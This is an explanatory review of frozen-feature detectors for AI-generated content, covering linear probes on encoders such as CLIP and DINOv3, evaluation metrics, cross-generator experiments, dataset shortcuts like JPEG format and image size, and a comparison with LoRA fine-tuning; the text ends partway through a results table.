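# Detecting AI-generated content with frozen foundation-model features

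## What a frozen-feature detector is and how it is scored

Detecting AI-generated content means telling whether an AI system or a person produced a given image, text, recording or video. A frozen-feature detector does this in two parts. A foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model trained on broad data, turns the item into a list of numbers. A much smaller classifier then uses those numbers to label the item human-made or AI-made. Training on real and AI-made examples changes only the classifier. The foundation model is called "frozen" because it stays as its developers released it. The approach goes back to *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023), and researchers have since applied it to text, speech and video.

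Detection of this kind is passive, meaning that it uses only the finished item (the term is from Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, 2026). A watermark is a hidden signal that the operator of the AI system puts in the output, and a provenance record is a cryptographically signed statement of origin that accompanies the file. Unlike passive detection, both depend on the cooperation of whoever made the content and on the mark or record surviving.

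### The pipeline

Call the item x. The encoder is the foundation model, or the part of it that turns an input into numbers, and its output f(x) is the item's features. The classifier on top is usually a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the features and compares it with a threshold:

score(x) = σ(w · f(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight per feature, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. *SSAFE* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses exactly this form for its image detector and labels an image fake when the score is at least 0.5. Since σ(0) = 0.5, this happens when w · f(x) + b is at least zero. Together, w and b define a flat boundary in feature space between "AI-made" and "human-made".

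To find w and b, the developer runs labelled examples through the encoder and minimises a loss that adds −log(score) for every AI-made example and −log(1 − score) for every human-made one. A confident mistake therefore adds a lot to the loss. Lee and colleagues point out that this problem is convex when the encoder is fixed, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

The detector in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, 2026) first resizes a picture, say of a dog, to 224 by 224 pixels. Its encoder, the largest version of Meta's vision model DINOv3, cuts the picture into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and passes them through 40 layers of computation that mix information between the squares. The encoder outputs 4,096 numbers for the whole picture, none of them labelled as "fur" or "fake". The linear head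 multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and then adds b. If the products came to 1.7 and b were −0.3 (invented values), the sum would be 1.4 and the score about 0.80, so the detector would flag the picture as AI-made. Cozzolino and colleagues trained only the head's 4,097 numbers (w and b in the formula above) and left the encoder's 6.7 billion frozen. They trained the head on 162,000 images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and as many photographs from the ImageNet collection.

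Encoders of this type produce a list of numbers for every square, and the detector has to reduce these to one list. Some encoders have a dedicated summary position for this. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, instead average the lists, whether they come from the squares of a face image, the time steps of a speech recording or the tokens of a video. They do this separately at every layer of the encoder and fit a probe to each. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, suspect that averaging is why their probes do poorly on photographs in which AI has repainted only one region, because the untouched area dominates the average. Lee and colleagues exclude such cases by defining "AI-generated" to mean that a model synthesised the whole image.

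One reason to freeze the encoder is a shortage of data. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites the risk of overfitting hundreds of millions of encoder weights to its 480 genuine and 2,400 fake utterances. Freezing also makes the result easier to interpret. *Characterizing Frozen SSL Encoders and Backends for Cross-Domain Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) freezes its encoders in order to compare the features as pretraining left them. If a weighted sum of the features is enough to separate real from fake, the encoder already captured most of the difference before any training on labelled examples.

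A nearest-neighbour classifier, which Ojha and colleagues tested alongside the linear probe, needs no training. It stores the features of many known real and fake images. For a new image, it measures the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers) from the image's features to every stored entry, and labels the image fake if the closest entry is fake. A variant takes a vote among the closest three, five or nine. The method requires more storage than a linear probe, and it has to search the stored entries for each new image. Ojha and colleagues used 720,000 stored images with 768 numbers each, or about 553 million numbers, while the corresponding linear probe needs 769.

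A linear probe needs nearly all AI-made items to fall on one side of a single flat boundary. Nearest-neighbour classification can work even when they form scattered clusters, as long as each item is close to some stored fake. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that an encoder called Perception Encoder scores below DINOv3 with a linear probe, even though its features separate neighbouring real and AI-made images more clearly. A mediocre linear-probe score is therefore weak evidence that the features lack the information needed to detect AI-made images.

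### Types of encoder

Encoders differ in what their developers trained them to do. The best-known image-text model is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million captioned images. A batch of N pairs gives N × N combinations of image and caption. Training pulls the features of the N true pairs together and pushes those of the N² − N false pairs apart. MetaCLIP 2, which Chuang, Li and colleagues introduced in *Meta CLIP 2* (2025), uses the same method from scratch on image-text pairs from the worldwide web, whereas earlier versions used mostly English pairs. Perception Encoder, also from Meta, adds a second round of training on 22 million captioned videos. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), Bolya, Huang and colleagues found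 that its best features for many tasks are in intermediate layers rather than at the output, so anyone building a detector has to choose which layer to use.

Image-text models place images and text in the same feature space, so the text features of a phrase can serve as classifier weights. *Generative Models* (2026), a survey, describes how CLIP uses the features of class names this way to classify images without task-specific training. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* applies this to detection. It initializes the linear head with the text features of "AI generated" and "a real photo", then adjusts it on labelled images.

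Image-only models learn without captions or other human labels, so their training is called self-supervised. DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) trains a "student" network to reproduce the output of a "teacher" (a running average of earlier students) when the two receive different crops of the same picture, and to fill in squares hidden from the student. It used 142 million images. For its successor, DINOv3, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) selected 1,689 million images from a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram images and added further datasets. They designed the model specifically to be used frozen.

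Speech encoders learn from audio through self-supervision. *Characterizing Frozen SSL Encoders and Backends for Cross-Domain Speech Deepfake Detection* describes a large speech encoder feeding a light classifier as the standard design in its field. It reports that one such encoder, XEUS, was trained on over a million hours of audio in 4,057 languages. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* uses two others, WavLM-Large and XLS-R. It averages each encoder's output over the last four layers and then over time, which gives 1,024 numbers per utterance from each encoder.

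For text, the encoder is a language model. Quaremba and colleagues feed a passage to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and take its internal state at the last token (the last word or word fragment). They use the last token because only its state draws on the entire passage. They then compress the 4,096 numbers at each layer to 100 and fit linear probes to those.

### Generators, and three senses of "generalizes"

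The systems that produce the fakes are called generators, and they come in several families. A generative adversarial network (GAN), such as ProGAN or StyleGAN, makes an image from random numbers in one pass. It is trained using the error signal from a second network that tries to tell its outputs from photographs. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, using a network to predict the remaining noise at each step. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image and decodes it into pixels at the end, while the newer PixelDiT works on pixels throughout. An autoregressive model predicts each piece of its output from the pieces before it. Most chatbots write text this way, and image generators such as LlamaGen do something similar with small image codes.

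Papers often report that a detector "generalizes" to unseen generators, but they use the word for claims of quite different strength. The weakest claim is that the detector works on a new generator from a family already in the training set, as when the head is trained on ProGAN images and tested on StyleGAN images. A stronger claim is that it works across families, for instance from ProGAN to a diffusion model. The boundaries between families are partly a matter of convention. Zhou and colleagues treat recent transformer-based diffusion models, such as FLUX, as fundamentally different in mechanism from Stable Diffusion 1.4, though both remove noise step by step.

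In both of these senses, "unseen" means that the head was not trained on the generator's output. The encoder may have been, because its developers may have collected training images from a web that already contained that output. In the remaining sense, "unseen" means that the generator came out after the encoder's training data were complete, which is the only way to rule out this pretraining exposure. Cozzolino and colleagues deliberately included two such cases, the diffusion models PixelDiT and Scale-RAE. DINOv3 dates from August 2025, while PixelDiT appeared in November 2025 and Scale-RAE in January 2026.

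A generator's release date and its family are independent, so a result can be strong in one respect and weak in the other. PixelDiT is too recent to be in DINOv3's training data, but it is a diffusion model and therefore related to the generator behind a head trained on Stable Diffusion images. The encoder's training data may also have included images from older diffusion models. The same generator can be new for one encoder and old for another. Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, came out after the original CLIP but three years before DINOv3.

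### Measuring performance

At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate is the share of AI-made items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-made items it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on AI-made items and its accuracy on human-made items. On the AIGIBench benchmark, Lee and colleagues' linear probe on Perception Encoder classified 98.0% of real images as real and flagged 78.8% of fakes, which gives a false positive rate of 2.0% and a balanced accuracy of about 88%. An older detector, CNNDetection, classified 98.2% of real images as real but flagged only 11.6% of fakes, so its balanced accuracy was 54.9%, a little above the 50% that a detector would score by calling every image real.

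The AUC, or area under the curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random AI-made item gets a higher score than a random human-made one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect; many papers report it as a percentage. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be excellent while the detector is useless as configured. Suppose that photographs score between 0.01 and 0.10 and images from a new generator score between 0.20 and 0.40. Every fake scores higher than every photograph, so the AUC is 1, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 the detector catches no fakes and its balanced accuracy is 50%. Raising b by a suitable amount would bring the balanced accuracy to 100% without changing the AUC.

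Milder versions of this happen in real tests. Ojha and colleagues report both accuracy and average precision, another measure that depends only on the ranking. For images from CRN, an older synthesis network, their linear probe reached an average precision of 96.7% but an accuracy of 59.5%. Moving the threshold can fix this, but choosing the right threshold requires labelled images from the new generator, which users of a detector often lack.

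AUC can also mislead because it gives equal weight to every part of the ranking. If 5% of photographs, perhaps heavily retouched ones, score above all AI-made images and the other 95% score below them all, the AUC is a high 0.95. Yet any threshold that keeps the false positive rate under 5% catches no fakes. Speech researchers often report an equal error rate instead, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine recordings flagged. That threshold may also be far from the one a user needs.

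The rarer AI-made items are in the material, the lower the false positive rate (FPR) must be. If 100 of 10,000 items are AI-made, a detector with a true positive rate (TPR) of 95% and an FPR of 5% flags 95 of the 100 and also 495 of the 9,900 human-made items, so only 16% of its flags are correct. Cutting the FPR to 0.5% raises this to about 66%. In general, if a share p of the items is AI-made, the proportion of correct flags is p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR). The last row of the table applies this formula to the rates that Lee and colleagues measured.

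| AI-made items in 10,000 | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 95% | 5% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.5% | 95 | about 50 | 66% |
| 100 | 78.8% | 2.0% | about 79 | 198 | 28% |

Ojha and colleagues tested on equal numbers of real and fake images, which corresponds to the top row. When AI-made items are rare, five of every six items flagged by a detector that looks dependable in such a test can be genuine. This problem is hard to notice with a small test set. The split of the face-video benchmark Celeb-DF++ that Pagon and colleagues used contains 178 genuine videos, so a single false alarm means a false positive rate of 0.56%.

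## Experiments that train on one image generator and test on others

Most of the evidence about frozen-feature detectors comes from cross-generator experiments. Researchers train a detector on photographs and on images from one generator, then measure how well it labels images from other generators. In 2023, Ojha and colleagues used this design to show how existing detectors failed, and then to test frozen features as a replacement.

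### The "sink class"

The older detectors were networks whose developers had trained every weight for the task. Of these, Ojha and colleagues examined CNNDetection most closely. Its developers started from ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and trained it on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 ProGAN images, many of them blurred or compressed to make the detector more robust.

CNNDetection flagged 63% of the fakes from CycleGAN and 59% of those from GauGAN, two other GANs. Among newer types of generator, it flagged only 3.1% of images from a latent diffusion model, 4.7% from guided diffusion and 4.9% from an open version of DALL-E, which is autoregressive. It labelled more than 99% of photographs correctly but also labelled nearly all of these newer fakes as real, so its balanced accuracy on them was 51% to 52%.

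Ojha and colleagues traced the failure to how the network learns to tell ProGAN images from photographs. Many GANs leave a regular pattern in their images, which appears as a grid of bright spots in a plot of the strength of each spatial frequency. The team averaged the fine detail of 2,000 images per generator and found such a pattern for StarGAN and CycleGAN, but not for the diffusion models. A network can separate ProGAN images from photographs almost perfectly by detecting this pattern, so it gains little by also learning what photographs have in common. "Real" then becomes what the team calls a sink class, a category for everything without GAN traces, including diffusion images.

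A plot of the network's internal features fits this account. ProGAN images formed one tight cluster, and ordinary photographs and diffusion images were mixed together in the other.

A badly placed threshold could produce the same results, so Ojha and colleagues used the true labels of each test set to pick the threshold that gave CNNDetection its best accuracy. This raised its average accuracy on the unseen diffusion and autoregressive images only from about 53% to 64%, which suggests that most of the problem was in the detector's scores.

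### Frozen CLIP features

To fix this, Ojha and colleagues proposed classifying images with features not trained for detection. Training the classifier then cannot reshape the features around the ProGAN pattern, so the classifier can still use whatever else in them distinguishes AI-made images. They fitted a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear probe to the CLIP features of the same 720,000 images.

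On eight test sets from diffusion and autoregressive models, the nearest-neighbour classifier averaged 82% to 84% accuracy, depending on the number of neighbours, and the linear probe averaged 82%. Two versions of CNNDetection averaged 53% and 58%. Average precision was 95.0% for the linear probe and 75.5% for the better version of CNNDetection. Training all of CLIP's weights on the same images gave about 52% accuracy, so CLIP's architecture was not the reason for the gain.

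The averages combine very different results. The probe reached 94% on the latent diffusion model at its ordinary settings but 74% on the same model with classifier-free guidance, a common option that makes an image follow its prompt more closely. So a detector that works on a generator can do much worse when the user changes one setting. Accuracy was 70% on guided diffusion, 67% on face swaps and only 57.5% on SAN, a network that enlarges low-resolution photographs.

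To test whether ProGAN was just a lucky choice of training generator, the team reversed the experiment and trained on 400,000 latent diffusion images and 400,000 photographs. The linear probe then reached a mean average precision of 97.3% on GAN images, compared with 60.2% for a fully trained network. A peculiarity of ProGAN can't easily explain transfer in both directions.

In 2024 Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues showed in *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* that the method needs little training data. They took captioned photographs from COCO, a widely used image collection, and gave each caption to a latent diffusion model. This paired every photograph with an AI-generated image of roughly the same subject, so a classifier could not rely on differences in subject to tell real from fake. They fitted a linear classifier to the CLIP features of these pairs and tested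 it on images from 18 generators.

With only ten pairs, the AUC was above 85% for the GAN and diffusion families, though lower for commercial tools such as Midjourney and Adobe's Firefly. With 1,000 pairs the average over all 18 generators was 88.4%, and with 10,000 it was 89.8%. The 2023 linear probe, trained on 720,000 images, scored 84.1% in the same test. Many different flat boundaries can separate twenty points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so if the one fitted to ten pairs also works on other generators, the difference between photographs and AI-made images must already be large and consistent in CLIP's features.

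Accuracy at a fixed threshold was much worse. As the number of pairs grew, the best threshold for unseen generators moved away from 0.5, so accuracy sometimes fell while the AUC rose. With 10,000 pairs, the AUC on commercial tools was 80.5% and the accuracy was 52.6%. Adding resized and compressed copies to the training set raised these figures to 87.0% and 67.3%.

The choice of photographs mattered more than the choice of generator. Training on ProGAN images instead of latent diffusion images cut the average AUC over the three groups of generators from 88.5% to 83.1%. Replacing only the COCO photographs with ones from LSUN, a collection covering a few categories of scene and object, cut it to 79.0%. With both changes, the average was 72.7%, and the AUC on commercial tools was 44.7%, worse than chance. Cozzolino and colleagues point out that the LSUN photographs are all the same size and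 that most have the same compression quality. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to recognise LSUN.

### Results with newer encoders

Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with newer encoders. They trained linear probes only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and photographs from GenImage, a benchmark with eight generators. They retrained the 2023 CLIP method and the specialised detectors on the same images, except for DDA, which comes with its own training procedure. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025) introduced DDA. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the generators in each benchmark.

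| Detector | GenImage | AIGIHolmes | AIGI-Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, linear probe | 96.4% | 97.2% | 86.4% |
| Perception Encoder, linear probe | 93.8% | 97.8% | 89.1% |
| MetaCLIP 2, linear probe | 89.2% | 94.2% | 90.7% |
| Original MetaCLIP, linear probe | 76.6% | 89.6% | 89.2% |
| 2023 CLIP method | 81.7% | 78.4% | 53.1% |
| Best specialised detector | 94.6% (OMAT) | 97.0% (AIDE) | 69.5% (DDA) |

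The GenImage averages somewhat overstate how well the methods generalize, because they include the training generator, its close successor Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Wukong, whose images have the same dimensions. On the other five generators, DINOv3 averages about 94.6% and the 2023 method about 74%. DINOv3's lowest score is 84.9% on ADM, the guided diffusion model that Ojha and colleagues also had trouble with.

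AIGIHolmes contains images from ten newer generators, including transformer-based diffusion models such as FLUX and autoregressive models such as LlamaGen and VAR. The Perception Encoder probe, trained on a 2022 diffusion model, scored at least 93.5% on every one. But two specialised detectors, AIDE and DDA, scored 97.0% and 96.3%, so these results give little reason to prefer frozen features over the best alternatives. The benchmark also has little room left to show improvement, since a Perception Encoder probe that Lee and colleagues trained on 45,000 images from many GANs and diffusion models scored 99.9%.

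AIGI-Now is a harder benchmark that covers nine recent generators, including GPT-4o and Google's Nano Banana, with two kinds of test set for each. *Align, Don't Blend* (2025) says the benchmark's developers built both kinds from COCO photographs. For the "pixel-artifact" subsets, they used the original captions as prompts, so that the fakes had much the same content as the photographs, and matched the file formats. For the "semantic" subsets, they wrote prompts for implausible scenes and then processed the images heavily to disrupt fine pixel statistics. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) trained three convolutional detectors on images from a version of FLUX and tested them on AIGI-Now, where their average accuracy was only about 52% to 68%.

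In tests by Zhou and colleagues, CNNDetection averaged about 77% on the pixel-artifact subsets and 50% on the semantic ones. MetaCLIP 2 averaged 94% and 87%. DINOv3 did better on the semantic subsets, with 89% against 84%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the newer encoders capture both fine traces and high-level signs of artificiality. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because the semantic images show strange scenes and are also degraded. A probe could succeed on them by responding to the scenes or to coarse traces that survive the processing.

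No encoder is best on every benchmark. DINOv3 beats the original MetaCLIP by a wide margin on GenImage but trails it on AIGI-Now. Lee and colleagues report that real and AI-made images overlap in the features of DINOv3, while Perception Encoder separates them without any labels. They based this on two-dimensional plots of the features, using a mid-sized DINOv3. Such plots can miss a direction that a linear probe would find, so this result doesn't contradict DINOv3's high scores.

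Lee and colleagues also found that generators form a small number of clusters in Perception Encoder's features. They used the clusters to pick eight representative generators out of 28 and trained a probe on 10,000 images. The probe's accuracy was 89.4% on AIGIBench, a benchmark that includes images from social media, compared with 88.5% for a probe trained on 288,000 images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The smaller set also included newer photographs, so the choice of generators may not explain the whole improvement.

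In August 2026 Cozzolino and colleagues published a more carefully controlled test. They also trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but used a version of GenImage with the file-format differences removed. They took the test photographs from RAISE, which was not in the training set. The table shows the AUC for six frozen encoders with linear heads. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP, and the three DINOv3 models are transformers of increasing size.

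| Generator | OpenCLIP | MetaCLIP | MetaCLIP 2 | DINOv3 base | DINOv3 large | DINOv3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (training) | 89.6 | 97.4 | 98.9 | 86.0 | 97.9 | 100 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 76.2 | 88.8 | 97.5 | 81.6 | 97.3 | 99.9 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 72.7 | 95.1 | 99.1 | 93.0 | 98.7 | 100 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 87.9 | 82.2 | 93.6 | 79.6 | 81.1 | 96.2 |
| FLUX | 84.7 | 94.6 | 96.7 | 96.4 | 96.1 | 99.6 |
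| DALL-E 3 | 95.0 | 97.3 | 96.9 | 98.8 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Firefly | 89.5 | 85.1 | 92.9 | 73.2 | 76.9 | 92.2 |
| Midjourney | 77.7 | 93.7 | 96.5 | 93.4 | 94.6 | 99.7 |
| Scale-RAE | 91.6 | 97.0 | 99.5 | 96.3 | 99.9 | 100 |
| PixelDiT | 83.6 | 95.1 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.9 | 100 |
| Average | 84.9 | 92.6 | 96.9 | 89.6 | 94.1 | 98.8 |

The average rises with model size within the DINOv3 family, from 89.6% to 98.8%. Two convolutional versions follow the same trend, with 88.2% for the smaller and 91.5% for the larger. The detector built on the 7B model also labelled 97.9% of the photographs correctly at its ordinary threshold.

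Results are weak on Firefly and Stable Diffusion 3. The large DINOv3 model has an AUC of 77% on Firefly and 81% on Stable Diffusion 3, and even the 7B model drops to 92% on Firefly. OpenCLIP has the lowest average in the table but scores 89.5% on Firefly, so Firefly's images are not hard for every encoder. Similarity to the training generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, also does not predict the scores well, since the base DINOv3 model does much better on DALL-E 3 than on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

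Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3*, found lower accuracy on ten commercial generators from the So-Fake-OOD benchmark, where frozen DINOv3 reached 73.4% and frozen CLIP 55.9%. Part of the shortfall came from how the detector combined the lists of numbers that DINOv3 produces for the squares of an image. Huang and colleagues ranked the positions of the squares by Fisher score, which compares the difference between the real and fake averages with the variation inside each class, and kept only the highest-scoring ones. After training on 1,000 fakes from one generator, a linear probe on the selected positions reached 87.5% on the commercial generators and 92.6% on GenImage.

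In *Reading, Not Adapting*, Guo, Dong and Gu (2026) look for more information in the frozen encoder's earlier layers, since the usual probe uses only the last one. Their detector combines features from many layers and feeds the encoder both the image and its wavelet transform, which separates coarse structure from fine detail.

### File format and image size as shortcuts

These experiments show that a detector trained on images from one generator can also detect images from many others under laboratory conditions, but they do not establish which properties of the images it relies on. If every photograph in a benchmark has some property that every fake lacks, a detector can score well by recognising that property, even if it is unrelated to how the images were made.

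File format is the best-documented example. JPEG saves space by rounding off detail in small blocks of the image, which leaves faint traces in the pixels, while PNG preserves every pixel exactly. Photographs usually circulate as JPEGs, but researchers tend to save generated images as PNGs. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues found this split in GenImage and several other datasets, including the diffusion images that Ojha and colleagues used (*Fake or JPEG?*, 2024). A detector trained on such data can learn to recognize JPEG traces instead of signs that an image was generated.

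In one of the test collections in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), both classes are JPEGs, but all the sampled photographs use one compression table and all the sampled StyleGAN images use another. A program could sort the sampled images perfectly by reading only the file headers. One detector reached an AUC of 99.6% on this collection, and there is no way to tell how much of that came from traces of StyleGAN.

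To find out whether detectors use this shortcut, Grommelt and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the Midjourney part of GenImage and tested it on photographs of faces stored as PNGs. It classified 80.5% of them as real. When they saved the same photographs as JPEGs at quality 95, a barely visible change, the figure rose to 94.8%, and at quality 60 it was 100%. The pictures were all photographs, so compression cannot have erased any traces of a generator, and the detector was treating JPEG traces as evidence that an image is real.

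Compression had the opposite effect on fakes. A detector trained on images from BigGAN, another GAN, classified every fake as real after the test images were compressed at JPEG quality 95. Such a detector would get excellent benchmark scores but miss almost any fake that someone had saved as a JPEG before posting.

Image size is a second shortcut. GenImage's photographs vary in size, with many around 450 pixels on a side, whereas each generator produces images of a fixed size between 128 and 1,024 pixels. Detectors resize every image to a common size, which leaves traces that depend on the amount of resizing. Grommelt and colleagues found that their detectors made more mistakes on photographs whose original size was close to that of the fakes in the training set. The detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images made mistakes mainly on very small photographs.

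To remove the shortcuts, Grommelt and colleagues kept only photographs with JPEG quality 96 and compressed the fakes to the same quality. They then restricted the photographs to roughly the size of the fakes and took equal numbers of real and fake images for each type of object. Although this left about 75,000 of 320,000 training images, accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a transformer. Accuracy when training on Stable Diffusion and testing on Wukong, whose images are the same size, fell by about 7 points, which suggests that the shared size had inflated the original result.

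Others save both classes with the same software and settings, as *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) does. Some earlier findings hold after the format is corrected. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) re-encoded GenImage at a single JPEG quality. This halved an odd effect in which heavy compression seemed to help one detector, but the detectors' ranking stayed the same. *BIAS-ID* (2026) found that the problem persists in two newer detectors, AIDE and SPAI, which give images lower fake scores the more compressed they are.

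Several results suggest that the format shortcut does not explain most of the success of frozen features. CNNDetection was trained on the same images as the 2023 CLIP probe and still missed over 95% of fakes from three newer generators, so the format difference alone was not enough for a detector to generalize. The supplement to *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* tests this directly by running the 2023 probe on GenImage images whose fakes had been JPEG-compressed like the photographs. The probe still largely ranked fakes above photographs, with an AUC of 85.4%, but its threshold was badly off, and balanced accuracy was only 65.5%.

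In their 2024 experiments, Cozzolino and colleagues also randomly cropped their test images, resized them all to 200 by 200 pixels and compressed them, which removes most differences in size and format. The average AUC fell from 89.8% to 78.1%, or from 90.0% to 85.2% when the training set included resized and compressed copies. Some of the original performance may have come from differences in size or format, but the processing also destroys real traces of image generation, and the detector kept most of its ability to distinguish generated images from real ones.

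Zhou and colleagues trained their probes on the standard GenImage, where the photographs are JPEGs and the fakes are PNGs, so the probes could have learned to tell the file formats apart. In AIGI-Now's pixel-artifact subsets the formats match, so a detector that only recognized JPEGs would score 50%. MetaCLIP 2 scored 94% there, so it must use something else. The 2023 CLIP method scored 81.7% on GenImage but 52% on these subsets. File format may have raised its GenImage score, but the newer generators in AIGI-Now could also explain the drop.

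The 2026 results of Cozzolino and colleagues are the strongest on this point. They trained on the corrected GenImage and took many of their test images from Synthbuster, which stores both photographs and fakes without JPEG compression, so a detector could not rely on JPEG traces to tell them apart.

### Subject matter and the source of the photographs

Matching the files still leaves differences in what the pictures show and where they come from. In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) tested several detectors on Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3, using photographs from two collections, RAISE and COCO. They made a separate set of fakes from each collection. For the same detector and generator, the scores could shift from mostly "real" to mostly "fake" when the collection changed. Two of the affected detectors,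 the 2023 CLIP probe and the related RINE, use frozen CLIP features, so freezing the encoder does not prevent this shift.

In 2024 tests by Cozzolino and colleagues, a fully trained detector that Liu and colleagues had published in 2022 had an AUC of 0.2% on DALL-E 3 images. A detector with no useful information would have an AUC of about 50%. This one ranked nearly every photograph as more fake than nearly every fake, which is hard to explain unless it had learned a real difference between the classes in its training data and that difference was reversed in the test. The 2023 CLIP probe had a milder version of the problem, with an AUC of 36.4%.

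Guillaro and colleagues tried to remove such differences by making each fake from a photograph. They gave the photograph to a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that fills in missing regions, but marked no region as missing. The model regenerated the picture with the same content, so that only traces of the generation process distinguished the fake from the photograph. They also produced variants in which the model replaced one object. In all, they made 309,000 fakes from about 51,500 photographs.

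A CLIP-based detector trained on these images reached a balanced accuracy of 73.9% on a mixture of recent generators and social-media images, compared with 45.2% when the same design was trained on ProGAN images and 48.5% when it was trained on latent diffusion images. Much of an encoder's apparent weakness can therefore come from the training set. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* points out that this dataset still leaves room for a JPEG shortcut because it does not match the file formats of the two classes.

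Many benchmarks also use the same source of photographs for training and testing. GenImage, for example, takes all its photographs from ImageNet. A probe trained on it can learn to flag anything that doesn't look like an ImageNet photograph. The probe will then appear to generalize to every new generator, while wrongly flagging photographs from elsewhere. Only a test with photographs from another source can reveal this. The probes tested on AIGI-Now, whose photographs come from COCO, pass such a test, as do those in the 2026 results on RAISE.

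Grommelt and colleagues also suggest that a detector trained to tell Stable Diffusion images from ImageNet photographs might learn the difference in style between ImageNet and LAION, the collection of web images Stable Diffusion was trained on. They add that it might learn to find the hidden watermark that some versions of Stable Diffusion put in their images. Such a detector would do well on related models and fail on generators without the watermark.

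No choice of test photographs can rule out pretraining exposure. In the ten-generator test, only Scale-RAE and PixelDiT are certain to be new to DINOv3, and the 7B model's AUC rounds to 100% on both. Exposure to images from older diffusion models during pretraining could still have contributed to those scores.

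## Comparisons of frozen and fine-tuned encoders

The cross-generator experiments do not show why frozen features do well. A linear probe on DINOv3 uses a stronger encoder than older detectors such as CNNDetection, and it keeps that encoder frozen during training. To separate the effects of these two differences, researchers have to compare frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same encoder, or compare different encoders using the same method.

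### The case for freezing

The argument for freezing follows from the "sink class" that Ojha and colleagues found in fully trained detectors. Fine-tuning adjusts all of the encoder's weights to lower the loss on the training images. If one generator's quirks are enough to do that, the encoder can lose features that would have helped with other generators, because the loss doesn't penalize losing them. A linear probe can also rely on quirks, but only those already present in the frozen features, and it leaves the rest of what the encoder captures intact.

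Their comparison of fully trained and frozen CLIP supports this beyond the diffusion and autoregressive images. Across all 19 test sets, including ProGAN, the fully trained version averaged 60.6% accuracy and the linear probe on frozen CLIP averaged 81.4%. The fully trained version had learned its training task, with 98.9% on ProGAN, but it scored only 66.8% on GauGAN, where the probe reached 99.5%. The fully trained version also ranked images far worse, with a mean average precision of 73.4% against the probe's 93.4%, so a misplaced threshold does not explain the gap. Full training did better on three of the 19 sets, by up to 7.5 points.

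Freezing preserves what an encoder has learned, so freezing a weak encoder brings no such benefit. Ojha and colleagues also fitted probes to two frozen copies of ResNet-50, and the copy trained as part of CLIP did better than the one trained to classify ImageNet photographs. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a probe on frozen DINOv2 scored 85.2% on GenImage, about 11 points below the same probe on DINOv3 and also behind the specialised detectors DDA and OMAT.

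### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Training every weight is the most drastic way to adapt an encoder. A common milder method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W and adds a small trained correction:

W′ = W + (α / r) · BA

The matrix B has r columns and A has r rows. The rank r limits how complex the correction can be, and α scales its size. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 16,384 numbers instead of 1,048,576.

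Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three encoders with LoRA, training only on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 part of GenImage. The table compares the balanced accuracy of the fine-tuned encoders with that of the frozen probes. Chameleon is a set of images from the internet.

| Encoder | Training | GenImage | Chameleon | AIGIHolmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP 2 | Frozen | 89.2% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| MetaCLIP 2 | LoRA, rank 4 | 73.4% | 81.7% | 82.3% |
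| MetaCLIP 2 | LoRA, rank 8 | 78.0% | 88.0% | 89.6% |
| Perception Encoder | Frozen | 93.8% | 95.9% | 97.8% |
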